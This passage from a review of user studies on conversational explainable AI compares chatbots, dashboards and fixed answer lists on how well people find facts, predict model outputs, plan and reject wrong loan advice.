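In other cases, the fault lies with the explanation. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops and can show the exact numbers behind its ranking. The numbers were faithful, but the chatbot presented them as "penalties", so a higher number meant a worse match. Four of the seven had trouble interpreting the ranking explanation. One asked why a laptop had a price penalty of 34%, and was confused that the system had marked a laptop down on storage, which they had never mentioned. Clearer labels would probably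 fix much of this, and Schott and colleagues propose showing how well each laptop matches instead of its penalties.

Out-of-scope conclusions are harder to attribute to either the explanation or the reader, because they require both an explanation whose limits are unclear and a reader who makes assumptions about what it leaves out. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers used simple models that they could explain exactly, so participants' mistakes can't have come from an explanation that misrepresented the model. Participants with more education did better on both kinds of statement, so differences between readers also mattered.

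In the Navigator study, the full Navigator roughly halved the errors on unanswerable questions compared with the explanation alone, from 71% to 34% for attributions and from 84% to 39% for curves. Designers can evidently prevent many of these errors with better support, even if the extra practice and instructions account for part of the difference. The people who still made errors had just spent about seven minutes asking a chatbot what they could and couldn't learn from the chart.

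## Does being able to ask follow-up questions improve understanding?

An applicant who sees "accounts −12" could ask whether that means too many accounts or too few, if the system took questions. Several experiments have compared systems that take questions with dashboards, written reports and fixed lists of answers. People found facts faster in a conversation and usually liked it better, but the evidence that they understood the model better is mixed. In the largest experiment, conversation did not help people recognise bad advice, and those who used the most fluent chatbot were the worst at rejecting such advice.

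### Finding a fact

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular free dashboard with similar functions. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people who had taken graduate courses in it. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with each system. One of the questions was whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a certain patient.

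| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard.

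These differences are large, but they measure how well people looked up information. Almost half of the mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, people had to open the right tab, select the patient and put the features in order. In the chat, they typed the question and read the reply. Someone could copy "glucose" from the reply without being able to say what the model would predict for the next patient, and the experiment did not test whether people could make such predictions.

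Every answer the machine learning group gave with TalkToModel was correct, but only seven of the 13 participants said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future. One explained, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

### Learning to read an explanation

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether a conversation helps people understand an explanation they have already seen. They showed 60 people, mostly students, a picture that a program had classified, along with an explanation. Half saw the output of LIME, which marks the most influential parts of the picture, and the other half saw a heatmap made by Grad-CAM. Participants then asked questions in a chat, and a hidden expert replied.

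Before and after the chat, participants compared three classifiers that had given the same pictures the same labels. They had to pick the most accurate one using only the classifiers' explanations. With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38%, little better than guessing, to 53%. With heatmaps, it rose from 82% to 92%.

The chats also revealed misunderstandings that the experts had not foreseen. Several participants thought the heatmap recorded the temperature of the animal in the picture. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Others mistook the explanation method for the classifier. Only 16 of the 397 questions were about what the colours and marks in the picture meant, so a better legend would have answered few of them. Far more were about how explanation methods work or basic terms such as "deep learning model".

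Everyone in this experiment had a conversation, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the test a second time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, added a control group and replaced the expert with software. Twenty people spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation. Another 20 chatted with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles pictures and text. The last 20 chatted with EMCEE, a version of LLaVA that the researchers trained further on synthetic conversations about explanations. The table averages the results over four attribution methods.

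| | Correct choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding (1–7), before and after | Trust in the explanations (1–7), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

Extra time with the explanation hardly helped, so taking the test a second time probably explains little of the earlier improvement. The quality of the replies seems to have mattered too. Three annotators rated a sample of replies and, on average, judged 83% of EMCEE's to be factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA's. Trust rose the most among EMCEE's users, even though about one in six of its replies was judged wrong.

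In both experiments, the researchers chose pictures for which the most accurate classifier also had the most sensible-looking heatmap, so that anyone who understood the heatmaps could pick the right classifier. For a fish, a sensible heatmap might highlight the head and the tail instead of only the head. But the researchers acknowledge that a weak classifier can also produce a convincing heatmap. Someone who had learned from the chat to prefer sensible heatmaps would then pick the wrong classifier. The experiments are good evidence that conversation helps people read heatmaps, but they don't show that it helps people judge which models deserve trust.

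The reading group also received no new information, whereas the chat groups could ask for as much as they liked. A page of written answers to common questions might have worked just as well.

### Predicting the model's output

Feldhus and colleagues tested whether InterroLang's users could predict a model's output. Participants read a text and then saw explanations of its classification in random order until they felt ready to guess the classifier's label. They saw about four explanations on average, and their accuracy was between 84% and 95%, depending on the type of explanation they had seen.

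The paper concludes that people predict a model's output more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. The evidence for this is weak, because only six people took part, four of whom had co-written the paper, and nobody was tested with just one explanation or with none. Two of the three classifiers were right 72% and 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanations and worked out the correct label would often have predicted the classifier's output. Some explanations also gave away the label, such as a sample explanation for an abusive tweet that mentions "multiple instances of insults".

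Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) ran a much stronger test in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first predicted people's incomes by intuition, then studied the model's predictions for similar people, and finally tried to predict the model's output for the people from the first round.

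Both groups had access to the same seven explanations, including the most important features, a counterfactual, and the effect of changing one feature. One group saw all seven at once in a written report. The other clicked on questions, such as which features had the biggest impact, and got the answers one by one in a chat window.

The two groups' intuition was about equally good, but the group that chose its questions predicted the model better at the end (p ≈ 0.004). The test statistic implies that a random member of this group would outscore a random member of the other about 65% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood the model, so asking people how much they had learned would not have revealed the effect.

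The advantage appeared only in the final test, not in the predictions people made straight after each set of explanations. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks, or justified their final answers by "work-life balance", an invented feature that had no effect on the model. The result therefore applies to fairly attentive people.

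*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a preliminary experiment with a chatbot that accepted typed questions. The researchers asked 42 people with work experience in fields such as marketing and operations to forecast hourly bike rentals with help from a model. They had trained the model on too little data so that it would make noticeable mistakes. Everyone saw the same charts of how each feature affected the forecast. One group could also consult a language model that had access to the forecasting model, and the other could consult a fixed list of questions and answers about reading the charts. The researchers then took this help away and tested what people had learned.

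| | Language model | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecasting error (bikes) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Regions of large error identified | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this, because the differences were small. That may be too confident, since an experiment with 42 people can easily miss a moderate benefit. But the experiment found no sign of the large advantage that TalkToModel had over a dashboard.

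Perhaps choosing what to look at next helps people learn and free conversation adds little to it, which would reconcile the two results. The "dialogue" in the income experiment involved no typing and no language model, but unlike the report, it let people pick one explanation at a time. People with the fixed list in the bike experiment could also pick what to read. No experiment has yet separated the effect of choosing from the effect of free conversation.

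### Making a better plan

People often want explanations to help them make a decision. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned an afternoon for a family. They had 19 goals to choose from, such as shopping or taking the children to a match, and too little time for all of them. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. A planning program worked out which goals could be combined and could explain conflicts between them.

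One group chose from fixed question types, such as "Why are these goals not satisfied?", and got template-based answers. The other group could type anything or click on suggested questions, and a language model translated between participants and the planning program.

The language-model group found the explanations more helpful for improving their plans than the other group did. But their plans scored 20.8 points on average, compared with 20.5 for the other group, and the difference was not significant. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the other found the best plan. Both groups took about 14 minutes.

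The language model saved people effort but did not lead them to better decisions. Its users asked 11.4 questions on average, half as many as the 22.8 asked by people using templates, partly because one question could cover many goals. They could ask whether any other goals would fit, while template users had to ask about particular goals. Answering the 11.4 questions took about 42 queries to the planning program.

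### Knowing when to reject advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports the most detailed test of whether explanations help people rely on a system correctly. The 306 participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answers. The advice was right for seven of the ten.

One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, either in a dashboard or through one of three chatbots. Two worked with buttons and menus, and one of these also related the explanations to the reasons the participant had given. The third used GPT-4 and accepted typed questions.

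Two of the measures below cover cases where the participant and the AI system initially disagreed. The first is how often participants who were wrong switched to the AI's correct advice. The second is how often participants who were right kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Button chatbot that used people's reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
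| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four explanation interfaces made people follow the AI system more, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so decision accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. But people who had judged an applicant correctly were much more likely to abandon that judgement after exploring explanations for the wrong answer, a harm that a company measuring only accuracy would miss.

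The GPT-4 chatbot scored worst on this measure, significantly below the dashboard. Its users also did worst on the objective test of understanding, which checked whether the three features they considered most important matched SHAP's ranking. According to the abstract, conversation led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference between the button chatbots and the dashboard on either.

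The advice was wrong for only three applicants, so each person's score for keeping a right answer rests on at most three cases. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their registered plan. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might mention reasons for doubt more often.

A better chatbot might not solve the problem, though, because all five kinds of explanation described the model and none gave evidence of whether the applicant would repay. The conversation could still make the advice look well supported. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their understanding, as participants did in experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

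### Why the results differ

The experiments had partly conflicting results because they measured different outcomes. Liking, speed, prediction and good decisions don't improve together, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. The planners felt helped but planned no better. The people who learned to predict incomes did not feel that they had learned more.

How much dialogue helps also depends on what it is compared with. It did best against a dashboard that people found hard to navigate and against rereading an unfamiliar picture. It showed little or no advantage over a list of prepared answers or a good set of templates. Kruschel and colleagues based their list on questions that people commonly asked in a pretest, so it probably covered much of what participants wanted to know.

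Follow-up questions also help only when the explanation leaves something to ask. Each question in the TalkToModel experiment needed one result. Predicting incomes took several results, because knowing which features matter is of little use without knowing what happens when they change. The bike model, like the two-feature loan model, adds up a separate curve for each feature, and those curves were already on the screen. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that the curves may have been enough explanation, and plan to repeat the test with a model that people can't read directly.

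Finally, people have to know what to ask. In the pilot for their planning study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that users often struggled to put questions into words, made little use of the explanations and asked a narrow range of questions. The researchers therefore added suggested questions, and in the main study people clicked on one for 61.7% of their questions. Kruschel and colleagues, whose participants typed their own questions, report only modest use of the available help. A rejected applicant who believes that a minus sign means "too few" has no reason to ask about it. The Explanation Navigator corrects this misreading without being asked.

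### What people ask next

Many of the logged conversations are short. In the planning experiment, half ended after one question and one answer, though a few much longer ones raised the average to 4.3 turns. People who asked the language model more questions tended to make better plans, with a correlation of 0.33. Persistent people may both ask more questions and make better plans, but there was no such correlation in the template group.

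When people do ask follow-up questions, they often want a different explanation. Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues designed a dialogue in which users could ask for a definition, more detail or an alternative (*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, 2024). In their example, a program classifies a beer as a Blanche, and the user asks why it isn't a porter. The program replies that the beer would be a porter if it were brown. The user isn't satisfied, so the program offers a second counterfactual that changes the strength as well. Stepin and colleagues report many requests for alternatives in their exploratory study, and conclude that systems should have several explanations ready.

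When a user asks for another explanation, the first may have been unclear, impractical or an answer to a different question. Another counterfactual would be a good reply only if the first was impractical, and the request alone doesn't show whether it was. In the chats about pictures, Zhang and colleagues classed 103 of 358 questions as going beyond the explanation on the screen. Some of these asked for a new explanation, and others asked about the method's limits.

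The order of questions may also matter. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people whose predictions had improved most with 15 who had not improved at all. Those who improved typically began with the most important features and then asked what would happen if a single feature changed. The others more often started with single features and stopped sooner. This suggests that a system could offer an overview first, but careful people may simply ask more questions in a more sensible order. Researchers would have to assign the order at random to test whether it affects understanding.

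Users' ratings of usefulness would be a poor guide to such a design. The people who improved most asked about changes to a single feature more than anything else, yet both groups rated those explanations the least useful.
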